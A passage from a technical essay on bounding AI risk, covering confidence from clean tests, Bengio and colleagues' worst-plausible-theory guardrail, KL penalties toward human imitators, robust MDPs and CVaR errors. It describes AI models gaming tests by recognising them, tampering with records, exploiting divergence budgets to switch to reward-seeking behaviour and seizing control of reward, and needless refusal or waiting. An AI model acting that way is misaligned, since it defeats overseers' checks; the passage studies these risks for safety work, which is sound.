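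Confidence falls because the clean run has two possible explanations. One is that the tests are independent and the system is very reliable. Even a very reliable system fails eventually, so this explanation loses support as the run grows. The other is that the tests are perfectly clustered and the system is slightly worse than the target. This explanation predicts a clean run of any length almost equally well, so it eventually becomes the more probable one. Littlewood and Wright had earlier found that favourable evidence can reduce confidence in arguments that combine two lines of evidence.

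Although confidence tends to zero as clean tests accumulate, it can fall very slowly. Under the third prior, it would take about $10^{16}$ clean tests to reduce confidence to 50%. In practice, that assessor's confidence has a ceiling of 93%, while the other two assessors reach a point where further testing weakens the case.

The worst prior also changes as testing goes on. Perfect clustering raises a system's chance of passing from $(1-x)^n$ to $1-x$, and the gain is largest where $(1-x)^{n-1} = 1/n$. After 10,000 tests, the gain is largest for a system that fails about 1 time in 1,100, and after 100,000, for one that fails about 1 time in 8,700. Past about 117,000 tests, the worst prior places the doubt at a failure rate just above the target. An assessor who picks the worst prior for one number of tests and keeps it for another will therefore overstate the guaranteed confidence. The error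 is small for the middle prior in the table, where the prior that is worst for a million tests gives 81% at 10,000 tests and the true minimum is 79%. The safe procedure is to fix the beliefs before testing and search for the worst prior again after each batch.

Whether the conservative figure is too cautious depends on whether the assessor can describe the doubt about independence more precisely. The figure is based on the assumption that every perfectly clustered system misses the target, although a good system could have clustered tests too. The calculation that assumes independence is too optimistic, because its 96% is not a valid lower limit for anyone who holds the stated beliefs. In another example, from Salako and Zhao, 100,000 clean tests support 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.000047 if the tests are independent. With doubt about independence, the same tests support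 only a limit of 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

Two kinds of evidence stop the slide to zero. If the system is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, a perfect system explains an endless clean run as well as clustering does. With probability $\theta$ of no faults and $\varphi$ of clustering, confidence then levels off at

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\varphi}.$$

For $\theta = 0.7$ and $\varphi = 0.05$, this is about 93%. AI developers can rarely use this approach, because a learned system is hardly ever free of faults.

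The other kind of evidence is a failure, because perfectly clustered tests would all pass or all fail, and a mixture of results rules that out. In an example about self-driving cars, where the target is one fatal event per hundred million miles, confidence approaches 100% with enough driving if there are a few failures, and falls to zero if there are none. Each failure also greatly increases the number of failure-free miles the company needs. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior belief in clustering is at least as strong as the belief that the system is very reliable, confidence is zero however far the cars drive.

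### Tests that cannot reveal a failure

A smaller example shows the same effect without the Klotz model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is bad, failing 1 time in 100, and a 90% chance that it never fails. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the tests cannot reveal a failure. The test cases might all be too easy, the program that marks the results might contain a mistake, or the system might be an AI model that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

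If these two possibilities are independent, the chance that the system is bad after $n$ clean tests is

$$\frac{0.1\,(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.99^n)}{0.9 + 0.1\,(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.99^n)}.$$

| Clean tests | Chance of a bad system | Chance if the tests surely work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 0.62% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 0.55% | practically zero |

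The first 500 tests are well worth running. After 1,000, the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the chance that the tests are blind, which more of the same tests can't reduce. The developer could reduce it by planting known faults and checking whether the tests catch them. If this cut the chance of blind tests from 5% to 1%, the floor on the risk would drop from 0.55% to 0.11%.

The figure of 0.55% is not conservative, because it depends on a bad system being no more likely than a good one to have blind tests. The stated beliefs are also consistent with the whole 5% chance of blind tests lying in cases where the system is bad, perhaps because the team that built a bad system wrote bad tests for it. The chance of a bad system then levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5.3%, nearly ten times higher. An assessor who wants to use the lower figure has to justify treating bad systems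 and blind tests as independent.

A log of test results can hide a similar assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next move or intervenes. In their made-up log, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A coarser log would record the four failures but not their types. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

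### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

Some AI researchers want to use cautious priors to decide, while a system is running, whether it may take a particular action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to that of a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the chance of harm, the result may be too low, whereas the true chance can't exceed the highest estimate, so the committee can act on that instead.

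The method considers only plausible theories. It ranks all theories from most to least probable given the data, and a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. A guardrail, meaning a check that can block the agent's actions, then rejects any action whose chance of harm exceeds a set limit under at least one plausible theory.

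If $\alpha < \delta P^*$, where $P^*$ is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the plausible list forever. The highest estimate on the list is then never below the true chance of harm, for any action at any time. The proof relies on evidence rarely counting heavily against the truth. One divided by the true theory's current probability never rises on average, so the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta P^*$ is at most $\delta$. As long as it doesn't, it stays above $\alpha$ and the theory remains on the list. The data need not be independent. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses a single cautious theory, but it holds only after some unknown amount of data.

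The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. In this invented case, three theories assess one action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 30% |

With $\alpha = 0.04$, all three theories are plausible and the bound is 30%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, theory C no longer counts as plausible and the bound falls to 1%, which is lower than the plain average of 1.8%. A guardrail that used this supposedly cautious bound would then be less cautious than one that used the average.

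Choosing $\alpha$ safely requires knowing a lower limit on $P^*$, the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory isn't among those considered, $P^*$ is zero and no $\alpha$ works, however much data is collected. If $P^*$ is tiny, $\alpha$ must be tiny too, and the list then includes many theories under which almost everything is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues saw both problems in a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. The agent began by treating 1,024 possible payout settings as equally likely, so a 99% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00001. They ran 10,000 games for each value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about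 as well as one that used the average.

The bound also held more often than the theorem guarantees, but at high values of $\alpha$ this was because of the less dangerous levers. For levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk. A reviewer should therefore check how often such a bound holds for dangerous actions, since a good record over all actions may come mostly from harmless ones.

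Even a correct bound on the risk of each action can allow a high total risk over many actions. One guardrail in the experiment used the true theory to reject any action with more than a 10% chance of harm, and its agent still died often. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

Faulty records cause the same problem as blind tests. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the theory that predicts harm from the theory that predicts *recorded* harm. If the recording later fails, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay on the list until the first failure. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt at tampering.

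Later work from the same research programme has moved away from relying on the worst plausible theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance of harm without pursuing goals of its own, and would check an action against several plausible readings of a safety rule. The paper also proposes rejecting questions that rest on scenarios with a probability of practically zero, especially where harm could follow, because the chance of harm given such a scenario is undefined.

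Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the fullest argument for this design so far. Their predictor tries to match the Bayesian average over theories, and its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by too much. They proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

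$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Suppose predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, before training has favoured any of them. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't give a number for $R$ or $C$.

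This bound addresses a different question from the 2024 bound. It covers predictors that have acquired hidden aims, and it measures danger by the Bayesian average, whether or not that average is right. Bengio and colleagues (2026) state that honest mistakes caused by too little data are out of scope, and they treat it as a separate question whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. The committee's problem therefore remains, because a predictor that reports the average faithfully will approve a harmful action if the correct theory is in a small enough minority. A safety case that used the 2026 theorem would need another argument to address that risk.

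### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

A common way to restrain an AI agent is to keep it close to a model that imitates trusted people. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often start from a model that predicts human text and penalise the agent in proportion to its KL divergence from that model. The reasoning is that people would not do anything catastrophic, so an agent that stays close to a model of people won't either.

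Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why penalizing an agent for diverging from an imitator of people can fail. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a 1% chance. By the usual training measure, the imitator is an excellent copy, with a divergence of only 0.01. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, so it receives no penalty. But the agent's divergence from people is infinite, because it does something they never do.

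An agent that wants a high reward can exploit this much further. The argument assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight:

1. Take an event that has never happened before and is simple to describe.
2. For each program that imitates people, there is a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the agent's reward as well as possible.
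3. The variant is longer by only $\Delta$ bits, the length needed to describe the event, the reward and how close to the best possible result to aim. Its prior probability is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data on human behaviour can separate them.
5. Once it happens, the agent can switch to pursuing its reward at a total cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits of divergence, however long it then continues.

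More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that this improvement grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. If the agent must seize control of how people reward it to get nearly maximal reward, a penalty based on the imitator may not prevent it from doing so.

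Assuming that the imitator rules out few actions is cautious when predicting what people will do but permissive when limiting what an agent may do, because the agent faces a smaller penalty for every action the imitator fails to rule out. The same reversal occurred with the monitor and the coding agent.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model close to the best available in 2024. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) over a whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral instead of negative. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it used almost none. An automated judge preferred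 the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

A divergence budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small amount of divergence to turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't demonstrate the disaster described by the theorem, because the behaviour was only rude and the model was not an ideal Bayesian. The practical lesson for developers is to limit the total divergence over a conversation. A per-word limit that looks equally strict in a long conversation lets the agent accumulate enough unused divergence to switch to the simple behaviour.

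The proposed remedy uses the same list of plausible theories as the harm bound. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates gives that action. If three models give an action 50%, 40% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true model of the people is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people.

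This restores a true bound, again provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true model's prior probability, but the system may often stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so requests become rarer. There can still be many of them, since a system that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would meet this condition and ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a collection of models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out the model that matters.

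*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) puts the pessimism in the reward instead. A penalty that kept agents close to the starting model helped them a lot when the reward model was ordinary, but made them do worse when it had been fine-tuned to be pessimistic. This suggests that a developer may not need the imitator to deal with everyday over-optimisation. The result is weaker evidence about the situations that worry Cohen and colleagues, because a reward model trained on past behaviour must also score events that have never happened, and these experiments don't establish that those scores will be pessimistic.

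## Setting a worst-case range for the environment

An agent's success on a multi-step task depends on many unknown probabilities. Each command that a coding agent runs could leave the files in several different conditions, each with its own probability. Analysts usually estimate these probabilities from past runs. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that the best policy for a Markov decision process can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates, so a policy that looks safe under the estimated probabilities may do badly if the true ones are slightly different.

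A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set, the collection of all transition probabilities that the analyst considers plausible. Let $P$ be one member of this set $\mathcal{P}$. Let $V(\pi, P)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns if $P$ is true, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The analyst looks for the policy that solves

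$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ V(\pi, P).$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed when analysts can solve this one step at a time. The method extends the Bellman equation, the standard tool for ordinary MDPs. With discounting, the robust version is

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ holds the plausible probabilities for what happens after action $a$ in state $s$. For each action, the analyst finds the probabilities that give the worst result, counting both the immediate reward and the worst-case value of the state that follows. The policy then takes the action whose worst result is best. Suppose a job has two stages, each succeeds with a chance between 0.8 and 0.95, and finishing both earns 100. Ignoring discounting and working backwards, the worst-case value is 80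 at the start of the second stage and 0.8 × 80 = 64 at the start of the first.

### What the floor guarantees

If the true probabilities belong to $\mathcal{P}$, the solution guarantees that the policy's average reward is at least the calculated figure. Individual runs can still fall below it. A policy that earns 10 in 85% of runs and loses 20 in the other 15% averages 5.5, so it meets a guaranteed average of 5 even though it regularly produces the bad outcome.

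A floor on reward also does not guarantee a limit on harm. With the earlier rewards of +1 for a passed test and −100 for a deleted database, a floor of 50 is consistent with a coding agent that passes 150 tests and deletes one database per run. To bound the deletions, the analyst has to fix the policy, count only deletions, and find the member of $\mathcal{P}$ that produces the most. If the model does not include password leaks, the agent could leak passwords in every environment in the set without lowering the floor.

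A developer may want the policy with the highest reward among those whose worst-case harm stays below a limit. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even deciding whether any policy meets such a limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The developer can avoid this problem by finding a good policy by any convenient method and then bounding the worst-case harm from that one policy.

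### Taking the worst case separately in each state

The Bellman equation works because it treats each state separately. This is valid if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. The name comes from rectangles, in which any permitted width can go with any permitted height. Iyengar called rectangularity "a sort of independence assumption" and warned that it is not always appropriate.

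Under this assumption, finding the worst environment for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities in each state to minimise the reward. Analysts can therefore use existing fast methods for ordinary MDPs. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that, with suitable sets, robustness adds practically nothing to the computation required.

Without rectangularity, even calculating the floor for a single given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, using a model with no decisions. The system earns 1 each time it visits a home state, so the worst environment is the one in which it returns home least often. The set of possible environments links the states by requiring the chances of entering each state to add up to one, as the chances of leaving it do. The reward can fall to a certain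 minimum only if some route visits every state exactly once before returning home. Anyone who could calculate the floor quickly could therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network contains such a route.

Treating linked states as separate makes the problem solvable and keeps the bound valid, because the rectangular set includes every environment in the original set. But the rectangular set also includes environments that cannot exist. In an invented example, a plan has two steps that fail with probabilities $0.5 + x$ and $0.5 - x$. The team split a fixed amount of testing between the steps and nobody recorded how, so $x$ could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. An analyst who takes the worst case for each step assigns both a failure probability of 0.7 and calculates 1.4 expected failures. The true figure is always 1.0, because $x$ raises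 one probability by as much as it lowers the other. If the company accepts at most 1.2 expected failures, the analyst's figure leads it to reject a plan that meets the limit.

The worst value of $x$ for the same plan depends on how risk is measured. If the steps fail independently once $x$ is fixed, the chance that both fail is $0.25 - x^2$, which is highest at the middle of the range, $x = 0$. The chance that at least one fails is $0.75 + x^2$, which is highest at the ends. Taking each step's worst case separately gives 0.49 and 0.91, instead of the true maxima of 0.25 and 0.79. An analyst who keeps the link between the steps therefore has to find the worst $x$ again for each measure.

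Rectangularity comes in two strengths, and an example from Grand-Clément shows how much the difference can matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that pays 1 and the other to a state that pays nothing, and after either the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which, but the answer never changes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the guaranteed average reward depends on how the analyst takes the worst case:

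| How the analyst takes the worst case | Floor |
|---|---|
| Separately for each action | 0 |
| Separately for each state, with a policy that ignores the past | 2.37 |
| Once for the whole run, with a policy that can learn | 4.29 |

In the first row, the analyst assumes that both actions lead to the worthless state, which is impossible. In the second, the best policy chooses at random forever. In the third, the agent picks at random once, sees what happens, and uses the better action from then on. All three floors are true, but the lower two would make the agent look far less useful than it is and might lead a developer to choose something worse.

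The gain from learning depends on the environment being fixed. If the good action could change between visits, the agent would learn nothing from its first observation, and a floor of 4.29 would be false. For a coding agent, a programming language may behave the same way for the whole run, while a person trying to trick the agent may change their behaviour.

### Keeping the links between states

*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) proposes uncertainty sets that keep some of the links between states. A smaller number of underlying factors determine the transition probabilities in many states. The analyst takes the worst case for each factor, so one factor cannot have different values in different states. The problem can still be solved, and the result is much less pessimistic where states share causes.

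Another option is to limit the total error across all states. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this as an example of a set that is not rectangular. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an estimated 1% chance of failure that could be as high as 5%. If every step has its worst-case failure rate, the plan has 0.5 expected failures. If the ten errors can add up to at most 8 percentage points, the worst case is 0.18 expected failures.

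But the smaller figure depends on an additional claim about the world. If one cause, such as a faulty software library, raises the failure chance to 5% in all ten steps, the true figure is 0.5 and the bound of 0.18 is false. Likewise, the two-step plan's total is 1.0 only if the failure chances offset each other. Separate worst cases are the safer default, and an analyst should have evidence for a link between the failure chances before relying on it.

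A further risk is that the computation may miss the worst case. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that only models that treat states separately are tractable in full generality, although many others are tractable in a weaker sense. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes recent algorithms for linked sets, including some that find the worst environment exactly but require significant computation. A less intensive search may stop at an environment that is bad but not the worst, and the floor it reports is then too high. A rectangular set may give a floor that is much too low, but the true worst case will not fall below it. When an exact search would take too much computation, a reviewer can ask for both figures, because the true worst case lies between them.

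### Getting the size from data

Researchers usually choose the size of a set by building it from a confidence region, a range that contains the true probabilities in a stated share of repeated samples. Iyengar used such regions, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) extended the approach. It uses a record of past behaviour to construct a region that contains the true probabilities with confidence $1 - \beta$, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. The policy does at least as well as this worst case with confidence of at least $1 - \beta$.

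The floor holds whenever the region contains the true environment. It may also hold when the true environment is outside the region, because that environment can be better than the worst one inside.

This guarantee depends on the region containing all the true probabilities at once. Suppose an analyst estimates 100 probabilities from separate data and gives each a 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that every interval contains its true value is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. To be 95% sure of all 100 at once, the analyst can use 99.95% intervals, even if the errors are related. The guarantee also depends on the data coming from the environment where the agent will work. If users change their behaviour once they learn what the agent can do, a region built from earlier data may exclude the new probabilities, however many observations went into it.

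If the record has no data on an action, the interval covers every possible value, so the worst case can be as bad as the model allows. Methods that learn from a fixed record often penalize actions that have little data instead of defining an explicit set of possible environments.

### When a larger set does harm

The choice of uncertainty set determines what the agent does, so a larger set isn't necessarily safer, even though enlarging a set can never raise the worst-case value. Suppose an agent can act or wait. Acting yields 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails, so its expected value is $30p - 20$, where $p$ is the chance of success. The analyst estimates $p$ at 0.9 and allows for an error of up to $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case value of acting is $7 - 30\varepsilon$. In the model, waiting is worth 0, but its true value is −5 because somebody needs the work done. The true $p$ is 0.85,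 so the true expected value of acting is 5.5.

| Allowed error | Worst-case value of acting | Choice if the model values waiting at 0 | True result | Choice if the model values waiting at −5 | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.1 | Act | 5.5 | Act | 5.5 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | Act | 5.5 | Act | 5.5 |
| 0.30 | −2.0 | Wait | −5 | Act | 5.5 |
| 0.45 | −6.5 | Wait | −5 | Wait | −5 |

With an allowed error of 0.03, the set is too small to include the true $p$, and the floor of 6.1 is false. With 0.10, the set includes the true $p$ and the floor is true. Once the allowed error passes 0.233, acting has a negative worst case, so the robust policy is to wait. The calculated floor is then 0, but the agent actually gets −5. This floor is false, even though the set includes the true $p$, because the analyst treated the value of waiting as certain and got it wrong.

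When waiting is valued correctly, the point at which the agent switches from acting to waiting moves to an allowed error of 0.4. Beyond that point the floor of −5 now holds, but the agent gets 10.5 less by waiting than it would by acting, so the set is over-cautious there. Waiting stands for any fallback action, such as stopping, refusing or handing over to a person. Developers easily give such actions a value of zero because nothing visible happens.

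The number of trials can determine which side of the switch an agent is on. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, $n$ independent trials put the estimate within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true success chance with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence, getting $\varepsilon$ below 0.233 takes 34 trials. If this is one of 100 probabilities and the analyst needs 99.95% confidence in each, it takes 77. With 50 trials, then, the robust agent would act under the weaker standard and wait under the stricter one. The stricter standard is the right one for a joint guarantee, but if waiting is costly, meeting it with too little data can do more harm than good.

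Exactly where the robust choice switches between acting and waiting, their worst cases are equal, so the robust objective favours neither. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing among such tied policies by how well they do in the other plausible environments. If waiting is worth 0, this rule favours acting, which does better than waiting everywhere in the set except at the worst point. The rule keeps the worst-case guarantee and removes some needless caution, but it no longer applies once waiting has the better worst case.

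### Measuring the risk of a whole trajectory

All the floors so far apply to average reward. To control the bad runs, analysts often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes (the worst 5% when $\alpha = 0.05$). CVaR is also the worst-case average reward over every reweighting of the outcomes that makes none of them more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. This limit applies to the whole trajectory, so the reweighting allowed at one step depends on the reweighting at the others, and calculating CVaR step by step can give the wrong value.

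*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) identifies an error in a popular method for choosing policies by CVaR. Chow and colleagues had proposed the method in 2015, and other researchers had since built on it, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles. The method tracks a risk level that changes from step to step. Its users believed it would find the best policy if they divided the risk levels finely enough.

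In the counterexample, a system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, a risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action gives 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the goal is to maximize the average reward over the worse half of outcomes.

1. Under the safe action, the worse half consists of the runs that start in state 1, so the CVaR is 0.
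2. Under the risky action, 20% of all runs pay −50, 50% pay 10 and 30% pay 100. The worse half contains all the −50s and enough 10s to make up the rest, so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.
3. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.
4. The step-by-step method instead reports 4.

The method gets 4 because it reverses the order of two choices. A real policy has to fix its action first, and CVaR then puts the maximum allowed weight on that action's bad outcomes. The method fixes the weight on state 1 first and then picks the best action for that weight. It uses the safe action when the weight is low and the risky one, which is worth 40 on average, when the weight is high. The lowest resulting value is 4, at a weight of 0.6, but no real policy can change its action in response to a weight that exists only in the calculation.

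The method therefore overstates the reward achievable in bad outcomes and understates the risk. If a safety argument used the 4 as a lower bound, that bound would be false. Using finer risk levels doesn't help, because the order of the choices stays the same.

The method is exact for a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show why it can fail for policies whose actions do. They studied a related example with three actions, again with $\alpha = 0.5$. The method calculates that the risk level on reaching state 1 is still 0.5, and at that level its policy takes the second action. But once the policy takes that action, the worse half of the outcomes all pass through state 1, so the level there should be 1. At a level of 1, the policy would have taken the first action, so the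 calculation is inconsistent with the policy it evaluates. They proved that for any policy whose actions depend on the risk level, the calculated value is at least as high as the true CVaR, so it cannot serve as a guaranteed lower bound.

Hau and colleagues found that a similar method for entropic value at risk, another measure of bad outcomes, has a worse fault because it can overstate the value of even a fixed policy. They also proved that a step-by-step method does work for value at risk, which is the threshold where the worst share of outcomes begins. But that threshold doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so it is better suited to limiting how often harm occurs than how severe it is. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far, instead of a risk level, avoid the error for CVaR but need more computation.

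A simpler procedure reapplies the same risk measure at every step. Managers told Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian that this seemed overly conservative, because it takes the extreme of something already extreme. Their paper *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) showed that the procedure can overestimate or underestimate risk.

In one of their examples, choosing the worst case separately at each step overstates the risk. A system makes two moves, each up or down, and loses 100 if they differ. The chance of an up move is either 0.4 or 0.6, and it is the same for both moves. The expected loss is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 in either case. An analyst who chooses the worst case at each step assumes a 0.6 chance of down after an up move and a 0.6 chance of up after a down move, and gets an expected loss of 60. This analyst would accept a certain loss of 50 instead, which is more than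 the actual worst-case expected loss of 48.

A case that understates the risk is just as easy to construct. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of entering state A, where it always loses 60. Otherwise it enters state B, where it has a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The analyst wants the average loss in the worst fifth of runs.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst fifth of whole runs | 70 |
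| Worst-fifth average at both steps | 60 |
| Worst case at the first step, worst-fifth average at the second | 60 |
| Worst-fifth average at the first step, worst case at the second | 100 |

The worst fifth of whole runs consists of the 5% of runs that lose 100 and another 15% that lose 60. The step-by-step calculation gives state B a value of only 50, because half of the runs in B's own worst fifth lose nothing. State A then looks worse than B, so the losses of 100 drop out of the result.

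The last two rows illustrate a general result by Iancu and colleagues. Using the worst case in the final steps always gives an upper bound on the risk, but using it only at the start may not. An analyst who adds pessimism only at the first step can therefore claim a false bound. They also proved that making the set of reweighted probabilities rectangular gives the tightest safe step-by-step bound. In this example, that bound is 100, which is valid but well above 70.

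### Choosing and checking a set

The analyst should first identify the causes behind the uncertain probabilities. If one software library affects five steps, the failure probabilities of all five should depend on the same unknown. The analyst can then calculate the worst case with and without this link. If the decision is the same either way, the simpler rectangular set, which leaves out the link, is enough. If the decision changes, the argument depends on the link, and the analyst has to justify it.

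The data and the required joint confidence then set the size. Because any one confidence level is partly arbitrary, it helps to solve the problem at several. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds this into the model with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Even without that method, an analyst can increase the size in stages and record where the policy changes. At each change, the analyst should compare the old and new actions on realistic figures, including the loss from any fallback action. In the example of acting or waiting, this comparison would have shown at 0.233 that the decision depended on an unchecked value of zero.

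A simulation can test whether the floor holds as often as claimed. The analyst picks a plausible true environment and generates as much data from it as the real record contains. The analyst then builds the set from that data, finds the robust policy, and checks whether the policy's average reward in the true environment reaches the floor. Repeating this many times gives the failure rate for that environment. The test should include environments in which a dangerous action looks attractive in small samples.

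Reviewers should also ask to see the worst environment the calculation found, because people who know the system can often judge it directly. If that environment combines conditions that cannot occur together, the set is larger than it needs to be. If people who know the system can describe a plausible environment outside the set in which the policy does worse, the analyst has to enlarge the set and solve the problem again.

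## Being pessimistic where data are missing

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. It suits tasks where experimenting is dangerous or expensive, such as choosing treatments from medical records. The record usually leaves out many actions, but the learner still has to estimate their value. Pessimistic methods lower each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, which has much the same effect as using an uncertainty set.

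### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose a record contains 10,000 trials of an action worth 1 on average, and one trial each of twenty other actions worth 0 on average. Each trial includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's estimate for the first action will be very close to 1. But the highest of the twenty single trials averages about 1.87, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of them exceeds 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore nearly always choose a worthless one and overestimate its value.

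Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the same data determine both the estimates and the choice, so the learner tends to choose an action whose estimate happens to be too high. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation. More data on the first action would not prevent it.

In tasks with several steps, the errors also spread. The learner estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the action its policy would take next. This is called bootstrapping. If the data never include that next action, nothing corrects its estimated value, but the learner still uses it to update the previous step. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the most inflated values, and the estimates can grow without limit while the real results collapse.

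### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang's remedy works backwards from the last step of a task with $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For each state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$, it calculates

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The method adds the estimated reward to the expected value of the next state, subtracts an uncertainty penalty, and clips the result to between 0 and the maximum total reward possible in the remaining steps. The policy takes the action with the highest result, and that result becomes $\hat V_h(s)$, the value of the state.

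In small problems, the penalty is typically a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the record contains that action in that state. With a penalty of $3/\sqrt{n}$, the good action in the example above scores about 0.97, and a single trial of a worthless action must come out above 3.97 to beat it. The chance that any of the twenty does so is about 1 in 1,400.

The result is a true lower bound if the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere:

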